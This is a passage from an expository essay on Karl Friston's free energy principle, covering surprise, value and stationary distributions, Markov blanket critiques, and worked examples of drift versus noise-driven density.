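The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle defines an agent partly by its stationary distribution. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2012) characterise an agent by the states it usually occupies, as a fish is usually in water. A state's surprise is −ln p, where p is its probability density for that kind of agent, so being out of water is surprising for a fish. Over a long time, an agent's average surprise equals the entropy of its distribution, which is low when the agent spends most of its time in relatively few states.

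They define value as ln p, which makes it −U up to a constant. Without noise, the drift never lowers value, so value is a Lyapunov function that rises instead of falling. But the value function doesn't determine behaviour, since the rotating point has the same one for every w.

Friston and Ao use this to argue against optimal control and reinforcement learning, which derive an agent's behaviour from a value function. If the agent only moves toward higher value, it can only approach a peak and stay there. They object that these theories describe "agents who would optimally do nothing", whereas animals wander, explore and repeat themselves. The objection applies only to theories that leave out circulation. When a planner computes a runner's best action from a full model of the surroundings, that action can still be to keep running laps.

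They conclude that keeping average surprise low is enough to explain adaptive behaviour. This alone doesn't restore the missing information, because the entropy of the rotating point's position doesn't depend on w either. In their account, the agent's expectations about how states change supply that information. They also count velocities among the states, so an animal that normally circles clockwise would find circling anticlockwise surprising.

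An agent can't calculate its surprise directly, because its sensations have many possible hidden causes. It can calculate its free energy, which equals the surprise of its sensations plus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the correct ones given those sensations. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a warm place or a cold one, and its sensation has a probability of 0.8 in a warm place and 0.2 in a cold one. The sensation's overall probability is 0.5, so its surprise is about 0.69. If the agent keeps its even beliefs, its free energy is about 0.92. Changing its belief in warmth to the correct 0.8 lowers free energy to 0.69. To lower it further, the agent has to act, for instance by moving to a place where its sensations are more typical.

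On this reading, an agent's goals are the states it expects to occupy, and it acts to make those expectations come true. A person expects a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and shivering keeps it there. Some later versions of the theory count a system as an agent in a fuller sense only if its model includes the future consequences of its own actions.

Friston and Ao measure surprise relative to what is typical of the agent, so low surprise isn't the same as inactivity. A fish lying still on a table occupies few states, but those states are very surprising for a fish. However, what is typical of an agent depends on the states it has been in. A person who has always drunk heavily would find sobriety surprising, but it doesn't follow that drinking is the person's goal.

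### Critics of the free energy principle

The theory needs a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and it uses a Markov blanket for this. The blanket is a set of sensory and active states such that, once we know them, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai argued in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that different papers had defined the blanket in ways that aren't equivalent. They gave counterexamples to an early central claim of the theory, that the internal states of any system with such a blanket move as if to minimise free energy. They also showed that some steps in the claim's derivation hold only under further assumptions.

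In a reply from the same year, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr used these points to clarify the role of circulation between the different groups of states and the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their clarifications make the theory more precise, but in making them they also concede that a blanket alone isn't enough for the original claim.

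Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest noisy systems, in which all influences are linear, in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022). They found that the required blankets exist only for a narrow range of systems, in which perception and action are unusually symmetric. A small example illustrates the problem. Let an external state e influence a sensor s, and let s influence an internal state i:

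e′ = −e, s′ = e − s, i′ = s − i

with independent noise of variance 2 per unit of time in each. The external state affects the internal one only through the sensor. Yet in the stationary distribution, e and i still have a correlation of about −0.04 once we know s, because i also retains traces of what the sensor registered earlier. The correlation is small, but it means that s isn't a Markov blanket, although it is the only physical link between the two.

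Aguilera and colleagues also objected that the theory equates the motion of the average state with the average of the motion. The two can differ because a system's response depends on its history. Defenders can reply that an approximate blanket may be good enough for a useful model. This reply is reasonable for particular organisms if someone measures how good the approximation is, but defenders who make it give up the claim that every persisting system performs inference.

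Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raised a different objection in *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022). They argued that what a living thing is changes over its lifetime, as do the states that are possible for it and the states that matter to it. A tadpole that becomes a frog has no single distribution of states to return to. Later formulations by Friston and colleagues respond to such problems by assigning probabilities to whole paths instead of relying on a stationary distribution, so that a developing tadpole follows a probable path. But every random process has more and less probable paths, so this generality makes it harder to say what the principle excludes.

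Friston has compared the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle of stationary action. No experiment tests Hamilton's principle by itself, but experiments do test the models that physicists build with it. If the comparison is right, the free energy principle can't serve as a criterion for goal-directedness, because a criterion has to distinguish goal-directed systems from others. Only a particular model of what an organism expects could do that.

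### Whether a stationary distribution is enough

For any process with a smooth, positive stationary density p, we can define a function U as −ln p. By definition, the process then spends most of its time where U is low. The existence of U is therefore as uninformative as the existence of a complete Lyapunov function in Conley's theorem.

The claim that U falls along the noise-free drift is more substantial, and it isn't always true. The derivation above assumed constant matrices. When D or Q varies from state to state, the drift contains an extra term, which Chaudhari and Soatto include in their general formula, and this term can push the process up the slope of U. They give an example with the potential

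Φ = (x² − 1)²/4 + y²/2

and a rotation of adjustable strength λ that leaves the stationary density proportional to exp(−Φ). Without rotation, the noise-free drift leads to a minimum at x = 1 or x = −1. At λ = 2, however, it raises Φ at a rate of about 0.68 at the point (0.5, 0.5). When the rotation is strong enough, Chaudhari and Soatto report, the process converges to cycles around the saddle between the two minima. The most probable states are then not where the process would go if the noise stopped. Friston and Ao's statement that value is a Lyapunov function for the drift therefore holds for constant matrices but not for every process with a stationary distribution.

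The density can vary without any drift. Suppose someone walks along a corridor with closed ends, stepping left or right with equal probability, with steps half as long in the carpeted half as in the tiled half. The walker takes four times as long to cover the same distance on the carpet, and so spends about 80 per cent of the time there. U is lower on the carpet, but the walker doesn't tend to move towards it in either half. SGD can also spend more time where its noise is weak, so a concentration of weights in one region doesn't prove that the loss drives them there.

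An experimenter can separate the two explanations by starting many runs from the same displaced state, with different random batches, and tracking their average position. In a bowl, the average moves back toward the minimum from the first step. In the corridor, the average doesn't change until some walkers reach a closed end, because steps left and right are equally likely and equally long from any point between the ends.
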